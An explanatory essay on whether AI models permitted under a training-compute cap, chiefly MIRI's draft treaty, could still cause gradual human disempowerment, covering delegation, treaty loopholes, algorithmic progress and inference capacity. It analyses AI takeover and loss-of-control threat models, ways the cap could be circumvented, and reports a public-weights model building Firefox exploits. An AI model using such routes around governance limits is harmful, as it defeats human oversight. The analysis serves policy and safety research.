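# Whether AI permitted under a training-compute cap could already cause gradual human disempowerment

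## The question, and how people could lose influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Writers on AI risk have mostly worried about a sudden takeover, in which a system far more capable than its makers seizes control. Proposals to prevent this often involve limiting computing power. Developers train a leading AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total number is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments could set a training-compute cap, a legal limit on how many of these operations anyone may use to train a new model.

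Some of these proposals would stop new models but leave existing ones in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a treaty, led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as an extinction risk. The treaty would halt the advance of AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using current AI that the drafters consider safe. Its main purpose is to prevent a takeover, but the drafters write that a halt would also be effective against other dangers, including mass unemployment caused by AI.

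A treaty capping training compute might not prevent gradual disempowerment. If it took effect tomorrow, no laboratory would train a stronger model, but an insurer that had begun replacing its claims staff with models it already rents would have no reason to stop. Neither would its competitors or the tax office. If existing models are capable enough to cause gradual disempowerment, the treaty would prevent only a sudden loss of control. If gradual disempowerment requires AI far more capable than any that exists, the treaty would prevent both.

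### What a cap limits, and what it leaves alone

A cap on training compute limits only some of what makes AI useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, divides AI development into stages. A cap most directly constrains pre-training, in which developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

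Post-training is further training of an existing model to improve its skills or behaviour. For example, developers might train a model on many medical scans or reward it for correct answers in mathematics. Post-training usually takes much less computing power than pre-training.

Inference is running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Models can use extra computing power at this stage to work through intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their answers to hard problems.

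An agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so it can carry out many steps on its own. For example, an agent can book a flight for an employee, while a chatbot would tell the employee how to book it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in AI capabilities since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used when models are run, and less from making models bigger. A permitted model could therefore still become more useful after a cap took effect.

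### Six claims about human influence

Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues made the argument for gradual disempowerment in January 2025 and published a conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, later that year. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the argument as six claims.

The first is that large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests. Wars and pollution count against this, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The second is that voting, consumer demand, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought keep them serving those interests.

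Within that second claim, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit control, and much of their case rests on this distinction. People exercise explicit control when they vote against a government they dislike or buy a different product. Implicit control works without anyone exercising it. A government that needs educated workers builds schools even if nobody campaigns for them, and an employer that needs its staff cannot treat them however it likes. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that Western states have treated their people well over the past 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and that economies grew best where states left people free to own property and run their own lives.

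The January 2025 version of the paper indicates the size of these channels with two figures for the United States. Consumer spending is near 70% of GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is near 60%. The two overlap because wages pay for a large part of what consumers buy, so people's explicit power as customers depends partly on their implicit power as workers. People without wages can still influence the economy through what they buy, but only by spending savings or money that someone else has agreed to give them.

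The third claim is therefore that systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve people less well. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. It would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented, since it would no longer depend on taxing their work.

Fourth, AI may win key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than people do, which would move the systems further from human interests. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know it is clickbait, but a maker who switches to something better loses the audience, and this would still be true if every maker had an obedient AI.

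The fifth claim is that problems in one system spread to others. For example, people might try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion. The sixth claim, the conclusion, is that humans could lose influence bit by bit, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

People could lose influence without any AI system deceiving anyone or disobeying. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm adopts trading systems that beat human traders, and a politician uses AI advisers to win elections. Their rivals see this work and copy them. Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that people would see the problem coming and use the same obedient AI to get out of it. He doubts that this is enough, because people can fail to coordinate even when they all see a disaster coming,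 as with a world war. He also thinks a government may not let the public have AI that is good at organising opposition to the government.

### How capable the AI has to be

Kulveit and colleagues write of "incremental" advances in AI, meaning that capability arrives in small steps with no sudden jump. They don't say how many steps the process needs, or that the models of 2025 were already enough. The main driver they name is "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and companionship, which is a demanding standard. Jedlička (2026), who criticises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes it to assume that AI will become more capable than human experts in many fields and that technical progress will continue uninterrupted, whereas a cap interrupts that progress.

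Some parts of the argument require more capable AI than others, and the economic part requires the most. In that part, AI competes with people across most mental work, including running businesses. In the story from 80,000 Hours, a company's share price plummets after its board overrules an AI that had a far better strategy, so the AI must be better than executives at their own job. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, likewise asked about a time when AI has reached or passed human level, and Duvenaud answered on that assumption.

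Duvenaud's reply to economists depends on how capable AI is. They point out that there is always more valuable work to do, and that a person can always be worth hiring at some wage. Duvenaud answers that employing someone brings trouble beyond the wage. Firms do not want to employ 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects firms to come to see all humans this way, as unreliable and a little alarming to involve in anything important. His argument works if AI is more dependable than people. If a person still has to check the AI's output, the AI is the source of the extra trouble, and the economists' point still holds.

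Some of the ways people could lose influence over the state require more capable AI than others. A government could live on taxes on AI profits only if AI already earned most of the money, so this mechanism requires whatever the economic one does. A state that no longer needs soldiers would require the same, plus robots. Bureaucracy could escape human control with less capable AI. 80,000 Hours imagines officials who find that they do not understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change them successfully. This could happen even if the systems were no better than the clerks they replaced, provided that the clerks had left and nobody remembered how they did the work.

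People could lose influence over culture with less capable AI than the other routes require. Media companies can use AI to make content more addictive, and people already spend long hours talking to chatbots. Wiblin estimated that he spends close to half his office time this way. Duvenaud thinks that whoever controls how ChatGPT frames a controversial topic has a large influence on the default answer. All of this is possible with today's AI. A stronger version of the cultural argument, in which AI agents with their own outlooks pass ideas mainly to one another, requires considerably more capable AI.

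Duvenaud said that gradual disempowerment is "sort of happening in a few small ways already". He thinks the most likely course is that people's ties to the state weaken for a while, perhaps until much of the military runs without them, and then something faster follows, such as a coup. If he is right, gradual and sudden loss of influence are harder to separate than the opening question implies. A cap might stop a new superintelligence from seizing power, but it would not by itself stop a group of people who controlled the permitted models from doing so.

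### Handing over a task and handing over a decision

An organisation that uses AI can hand over both work and authority. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, that delegation includes assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into pieces and passing them on. An organisation can hand over one without the other. Task delegation is giving a piece of work to AI so that no person does it. Delegation of authority is letting an AI system's output decide a matter without a person judging each case.

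A complaints office can delegate a task to an AI system without delegating authority. When a customer emails to ask for a refund on a late delivery, the system looks up the order and drafts a reply granting the refund. A clerk checks the draft against the order and sends it, so the clerk still makes the decision. If the system grants or refuses the refund and sends the email itself, the office has delegated authority as well. Tomašev and colleagues use a similar contrast. They would put stricter safeguards around sending an email than around drafting one, because nobody can take back an email that has gone to a customer.

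The first arrangement can turn into the second without anyone choosing it. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. A clerk who has time to judge 40 drafts a day can only approve them if the number rises to 4,000. The AI is then deciding the cases, even though the procedure still includes a human decision.

The two kinds of delegation also weaken people in different ways. If 500 clerks lose their work and one manager still rules on every refund, a human keeps the authority, but the clerks lose their wages and the bargaining power that came from their employer's need for them. A benefits agency could instead let a model decide who is eligible and give its staff other work. The staff would keep their jobs, but applicants would lose the official who could have listened to them. The full worry is mass economic delegation,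 in which both happen across most office work in most large organisations.

A careless or hard-pressed organisation can hand decisions to a poor AI system, so delegating authority does not require outstanding AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that systems well short of human ability in all fields can still be hard to control if organisations deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

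### The chain from a cap to disempowerment

For a world with a training-compute cap to slide into gradual disempowerment anyway, five things have to be true:

1. The cap leaves capable models in use.
2. Those models, with whatever improvement the cap still allows, can do most office work.
3. Organisations hand that work over, and the authority to decide along with it.
4. The handover removes human influence over companies, governments and culture.
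5. The loss is hard to reverse.

Each link needs its own evidence. A model can pass every professional test and go unused because no manager trusts it, and a company can automate its whole back office while its owners, customers and regulators keep as much say as before. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise require a separate argument for each step in their version of the later links. In that version, people transfer authority, their agency erodes, they lose any realistic way to restore it, and their disempowerment becomes permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki write that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

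Each link can fail separately, but several depend on how well the models do the work. If they do it only passably, organisations will hand over less of it and keep staff who could take it back. Much better models would strengthen the third and fifth links as well as the second.

A halt as long as the one Scher and colleagues have in mind could give organisations decades to rebuild themselves around a fixed set of models, so slow adoption would not protect people for long. It would also give voters and courts those decades to find out which decisions they wanted back. The halt could weaken one of the pressures in the original argument, too. Duvenaud expects investors to stop putting money into human skills because people will ultimately be less competitive than machines, but investors who believed the halt would last would have less reason to think so. The length of the halt matters much less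 if the permitted models cannot do most office work, and their ability depends on when the cap takes effect and what it allows.

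## What a training-compute cap would leave in use

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal for a training-compute cap, a draft treaty, in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version from May 2026, keeps the same limits.

The treaty lets anyone make a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Anything larger is illegal. Models made before the treaty may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

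### What the numbers mean

The drafters check their limits against a cluster of 16 H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia. Together the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory has. Owners would have to keep any larger cluster in a monitored facility, so 16 chips is roughly the most someone could use to train a model in secret.

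An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, meaning the chips average half their top speed. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Each chip then does 990 trillion operations per second, and 16 chips do 1.58 × 10¹⁶ a second, or about 1.37 × 10²¹ a day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take 730 days. With 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation, it would take four years.

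| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Run needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | No further training of a model made before the treaty | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | No training, apart from approved exceptions | 730 days |

A company with 1,600 H100s could do the same run in about a week. It would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Any large AI company could therefore exceed the cap very easily, while someone hiding a small cluster would find it hard to reach.

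The cap is also low compared with the compute used to train models that people already use. DeepSeek-R1, released by a Chinese company in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released that August, took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI described both as near the frontier when it wrote. Under the treaty, nobody could legally train either again. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 above 10²⁵, the first of which was GPT-4.

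### What the treaty leaves alone

All of these models would stay legal, as would any other model made before the treaty took effect. The treaty allows up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training on such a model, about 2.5% of the total compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The limit applies to each run, so negotiators would still have to decide whether several smaller runs on the same model should be added together.

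Companies could also keep selling access to their models. Scher and colleagues give running existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use of AI chips. Inspectors would check that a data centre was running models and not training them. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so chips joined by slow cables can serve customers but cannot do large-scale training. It is much harder to find out what customers use a model for, and the use that worries the drafters is research towards superintelligence. None of the fifteen articles restricts which jobs an employer may give to an existing model.

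Some provisions would limit inference indirectly. Owners would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The United States and China could limit yearly chip production to replacements for old chips plus a "modest expansion", and research into more efficient AI chips would stop. If demand for AI labour grew quickly, these rules could make it scarce and expensive. But the halt would free the chips that companies now use to develop new models.

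The treaty also restricts research on algorithms, because better algorithms would let developers make more capable models without exceeding the cap. It bans or controls work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular applications stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities, and the drafters say they want to encourage it, giving industrial automation as one example. A software firm could probably still legally adapt an existing model to insurance claims.

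Scher and colleagues left existing models in use to preserve the benefits of AI, and because they thought that permission to keep running AI chips would give countries a reason to join. They also judged, as of August 2025, that existing models did not seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive measures than they propose.

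Their judgement was about the models of August 2025, but the exemption covers every model made before the treaty takes effect. MIRI roughly imagined this happening one to two years after it wrote, between late 2026 and late 2027. Each year of delay adds another year's frontier models to those that people may keep. For gradual disempowerment, the start date probably matters more than whether the cap is 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP, because the cap only limits what people may train later.

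### Why MIRI did not set the cap to protect jobs

MIRI considered setting the cap either to prevent superintelligence or to stop anyone from ever training a model more capable than those that already exist. The second aim would require a very low threshold. MIRI writes that someone concerned about job loss might prefer the second aim, because even marginal improvements to current AI could have a big effect on jobs.

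MIRI chose the first aim. It wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and it hopes that the dangerous level lies above today's best models. Nobody knows how far above, or how much training compute would reach it. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right decision is to brake, so it recommends keeping new models below the existing frontier. The two aims lead to similar caps for now, but they could later require different ones. If evidence showed that somewhat stronger models posed little risk of a takeover, MIRI's reasoning would support raising the cap, but someone worried about jobs would object.

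The remark about job loss presents it as a result of further improvements. But even a cap of zero would leave every existing model in use. Scher and colleagues do suggest that world leaders might keep the halt in place until they have dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power.

### How other proposals treat existing models

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), goes much further. It also draws the line at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of anything above it. The ban makes no exception for models trained before the treaty, so companies would have to stop using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B and delete their copies. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, both developers and users would have to show that they were following safety rules. Governments would review the line every year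 and, Miotti expects, lower it as algorithms improved, so a legal model could become illegal the following year.

In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti proposes a single international institution to do research on advanced AI, and argues that the cap would not impede the vast majority of AI innovation. That was easier to argue in 2023, when far fewer models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Today his treaty would take away many of the models that businesses rent.

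*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with no fixed threshold. National AI safety institutes would choose one, examine models above it during development, and have governments pause any that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers could continue work on models that passed. The provisions cover development and do not require anyone to withdraw a model already in use. The paper excludes labour-market risks because the proposals it reviews do not directly apply to those risks.

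The caps in those proposals vary widely. One treaty draft would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI suggests a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It also suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of new methods for running models, since some could drastically change what existing models can do. Few proposals address existing models, and this one covers improvements to them, not their use.

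Several proposals from 2026 aim to slow frontier AI development rather than stop it. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when developers create AI above a given level of capability. Customers could still adopt AI below that level as fast as they wanted.

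One of these proposals would probably increase the use of existing models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of an AI company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. Larsen and Dean regard the policy as a stopgap before a stricter agreement, and their main concern is an AI takeover. But by making more computing power available for customers' work during that year, the policy might speed up the handover of work to AI, which would concern someone worried about gradual disempowerment.

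The AI Futures Project, the research group that Larsen and Dean write for, sets out a longer plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to an unofficial guide, *A short summary of AI 2040*, the two countries first stop all new training, probably by checking that chips do only inference. Existing models keep running in the meantime. Training later resumes under joint rules that require companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

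### Whether an unreleased model counts as existing

A laboratory can finish a model months before releasing it. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the relevant date is when the laboratory created the model, not when it released it. An unreleased model finished the day before the treaty took effect would be as legal as one that millions of people had used for a year.

The drafters' stated purpose is the narrower one of preserving access to "current, safe AI applications". A government could argue that a model nobody outside the laboratory had tested did not qualify, but the draft has no procedure for deciding whether it does. The treaty's technical body may test models that developers make or post-train under the approval system, but not models that were finished earlier and have not been changed since.

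A laboratory that had already spent more than 10²⁴ FLOP on an unfinished training run when the treaty took effect would have to stop. But it could argue that the partly trained model already existed, and that it was therefore allowed to add another 10²³ FLOP as post-training. Developers who saw the treaty coming would also have a reason to rush to finish their largest runs. The best legal model could then be considerably more capable than any the public had seen during the negotiations.

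Negotiators could close this gap by exempting only models released before a certain date, or by requiring an outside audit before a first release. Miotti's treaty would not have this gap, because it would bar laboratories from even possessing a model above the cap. If the exemption stayed as drafted, a laboratory could also keep its best model for itself. Its staff could then delegate work to a more capable system than anyone else had, and other developers could not legally train one to match it.

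### Whether anyone could withdraw downloaded models

Some developers keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it, so they can withdraw it by switching off the service. Miotti's treaty requires emergency plans that include this step. Other developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable chips can then download them and run the model without the developer's help.

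Scher and colleagues conclude that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. They think governments could prevent large modifications, because those take many chips. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) likewise contrasts software, which costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, with AI chips, which are scarce, expensive and very hard to make.

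Chips might still offer a way to withdraw a model. Aguirre describes chips that would perform only a licensed amount of inference before needing new permission, which a regulator could withhold to turn a model off. Using an estimate from 2024, Scher and colleagues expect chip controls that could withstand a capable government to take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions could be ready in months, and they think fitting controls to existing chips might take one to two years. Small clusters would still be a problem, since the draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring.

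Copies that a ban misses matter less for gradual disempowerment than for terrorism. A terrorist needs only one working copy of a model, so a ban that missed a few thousand would not prevent terrorist use. Gradual disempowerment requires large organisations to use AI openly and widely. A bank that ran a forbidden model across all its branches would probably need more than 16 chips, and its staff, auditors and competitors could report it. A ban could therefore stop most of the delegation that threatens human influence even if hobbyists ignored it.

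Withdrawing models would be easier if developers had never published the most capable weights. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the plan's advice against releasing frontier weights, partly because users can easily remove the safeguards and secret projects could build on the weights. A government that expected to withdraw models would have to act on this advice years ahead.

### Three cases

These proposals would leave people with different sets of models, and the risk of gradual disempowerment depends on which set they have.

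In the *models-withdrawn* case, governments ban the use of existing models above a low cap, as Miotti proposes. The models that remain legal might be more capable than the cap suggests, because the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate MIRI cites. At that rate, developers two years after DeepSeek-R1 could match it with about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what the cap allows. Withdrawing the larger models would then return businesses to roughly the AI of early 2025, plus whatever downloaded models people kept illegally.

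In the *high-cap* case, governments set the cap above the largest training run so far, and developers keep releasing models more capable than today's until they reach it. This may be the easiest kind of cap to agree on politically. A reader commenting on MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and a Californian law at 10²⁶, which is 10 and 100 times higher than MIRI's cap. The treaty by Scholefield and colleagues could have a similar effect if strong new models passed their audits, and so could the AI Futures Project's plan once training resumed. Only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s in that plan, according to the introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. The figure shows that people who favour a slowdown can still expect nearly all paid work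 to disappear during one, but it comes from a scenario with far more capable AI, so it isn't evidence about what existing models could do.

In the *models-kept* case, people keep every model made before the cap took effect, including those trained with more compute than it allows, and nobody may train a stronger one. Scher and colleagues' treaty would have this result. Many of these models are already in use, so researchers can now test part of what might follow.

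## How permitted models can become more useful without larger training runs

OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to *AI software progress*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI. Under a cap, developers and their customers could look for similar gains by finding better training methods, post-training existing models for particular jobs, using more computing power on each task, or running more copies at once.

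### Better algorithms and data

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is the roughly threefold yearly fall that MIRI cites.

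If a government sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and this trend continues, after three years developers would need 27 times less compute (3 × 3 × 3) to reach the same performance. A training run at the cap would then match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP that used the original methods.

Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training. Most newer estimates also cover some post-training, and most are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a single scale of capability, gives a main estimate of sixfold a year. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute. The results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and one commenter argued that such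 a wide spread makes the method unreliable. Scher himself expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed all of these estimates in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he joked that it might depend on what he had eaten for breakfast. Over three years, the choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

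| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain after three years | Old-method run that a 10²⁴ FLOP run would match |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's 2026 interval) | 8× | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3× (2024 estimate) | 27× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10× (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 1,000× | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 20× (Scher's expectation) | 8,000× | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The higher rates may not apply to models better than any that exist. Scher measured how soon a developer can match an existing model with less compute. Matching a model is easier than building a better one, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used 3% of its training compute. But Epoch AI points out that distillation cannot take developers past the best model they already have.

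This matters most where people keep their old models, because a new model that only matches an old one adds little except a lower price. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need methods 500 times more efficient to match it, which would take almost six years if efficiency improved threefold a year and under three years if it improved tenfold. The gap to today's best models could be smaller, because GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, or larger, because developers have since released better models than either.

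A compute cap alone would not stop this research, and every laboratory could use a better method in its next legal run once someone published it. A ban on algorithm research would slow the development of new methods, and inspectors could also check which methods developers use. MIRI suggests a whitelist of algorithms for the runs that its treaty would monitor. Developers could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would flag anything newer. A developer with a secret method could then use it undetected only in runs below 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the cap.

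Even a cap alone might indirectly slow progress in methods, because some methods help more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared small models trained with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total efficiency gain from modern methods exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On this account, much of the measured progress came from developers making their runs bigger, which a cap would limit.

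The researchers ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ rests on a very long extrapolation. Ho also notes that AI improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. Developers now filter their data carefully and use existing models to write more of it, which they could continue to do under a cap. The usual count of training compute excludes the operations an older model used to write the data, and a cap based on that count would exclude them too.

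Developers could also use existing models to find better algorithms. A cap on training compute alone would allow this, which is probably its most dangerous gap. Ho expects shortages of computing power to hold such research back, but he gives about a 15% chance that automated AI research would produce 100,000-fold progress in a single year. AI could not yet automate that research in October 2026, according to a test by Epoch AI (summarised in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

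### Post-training on records of particular jobs

An insurer has years of claims on file, each with the submitted documents and its staff's decision. It could post-train an existing model to imitate those decisions. It could also have the model attempt old claims and reward it for correct answers.

The treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow 10²³ FLOP for this. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers inside it) to process each token (a word or part of one). Epoch AI put the figure for GPT-5 between 50 and 300 billion. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, so the limit would allow training on about 170 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates from the speed of human thought that an employee gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 170 billion tokens would cover everything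 the insurer's staff read, thought and wrote over a combined 2,900 or so years of work. The insurer's files contain only a small part of that, so it would probably run out of records long before it reached the limit.

Learning by trial and error uses up the allowance faster, because the model has to produce each attempt before it can learn from it. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. With the same model size, the allowance would cover between 125,000 and 1.25 million attempts at such a task, which is still a lot of practice for one occupation.

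The best-measured gain from post-training comes from teaching models to reason step by step. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models did as well on hard science and mathematics questions as older models with roughly ten times the training compute. A computer can check the answers to those questions, but a claims decision is harder to grade because the file may show what the staff decided but not whether they were right. OpenAI and Anthropic are nonetheless spending billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for training models, so they evidently expect the method to work beyond mathematics.

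The treaty's limit would constrain a laboratory that wanted to improve a model at everything. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The treaty would allow that much for DeepSeek-R1, but for a model as large as Grok 4, 1% would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 50 times the limit. So the treaty would permit an insurer's claims model but could well prevent the next general advance as large as reasoning. Some people think training on job records alone would be enough to automate most office work. If so, specialized training like the insurer's matters more than general training.

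### More computing power for each task

Users can also get better work from a model without training it. Davidson and colleagues reviewed several ways to do this. A user can write better instructions, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, build software that splits a job into steps and feeds them to the model in order, or ask for many answers and keep the best one.

To compare these improvements, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a 20-fold one. They worked from published results and ran no experiments. Each technique helped with different tasks, so multiplying the gains together would not give a valid total.

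These techniques become more attractive as AI gets cheaper. The price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Stewart reports a newer estimate, by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, of about 13-fold a year over the past three years. A cap would probably slow this decline, since some of it comes from newly trained models that do the same work with fewer operations. But prices also fall because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers, which a training cap doesn't restrict.

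Epoch AI calculated that, at 2025 prices, GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. A company could buy between 5 and 100 attempts for the price of one by an engineer. This is useful in programming, where a test shows which attempt worked. If a manager has to read 20 draft contracts to find the good one, the company saves little. Epoch AI also notes that people can do many tasks that AI cannot do however much inference it uses.

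A model that anyone can download can do a great deal when its users spend more on each task. Epoch AI researchers asked GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, to find ways to attack recent versions of Firefox. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each with no human help, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. They think a stronger model might succeed, but so might the same model with better prompts, which no cap on training would prevent.

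Governments would find it hard to restrict this kind of improvement. Davidson and colleagues point out that a wide range of people can enhance a frontier model, and a company's instructions and software for its own agents look much like other office software.

### More copies at once

Once a model can do a job, the number of chips determines how much of that job it can take over. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips run agents far better than their raw speed implies. When Artificial Analysis replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, an Nvidia GB300 handled 57.5 sessions at once at an acceptable speed, compared with 1.4 for the older H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance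 Leap Over Hopper*.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 provides a starting point for converting this capacity into workers. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a worker processes 240,000 tokens a day, that equals 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million "digital workers", running on the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips. The table extends the estimate to the whole world.

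| Step | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in January 2026 | 15 million H100-equivalents | All are installed and working |
| Chips running models | 6.6 million | Every owner uses 44% for inference, as OpenAI did |
| Workers in January 2026 | 96 million | Each chip does as much as OpenAI's did, with models like GPT-5 |
| Workers in mid-2026 | About 200 million | Capacity grew for six months at 4.6-fold a year |

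The chip count comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total also assumes that agents have enough suitable work to stay busy and that a token is worth as much in other office jobs as in the jobs Epoch AI considered. The total is extremely uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI alone ran from 400,000 to 300 million workers, which becomes 12 million to 9 billion under the same scaling.

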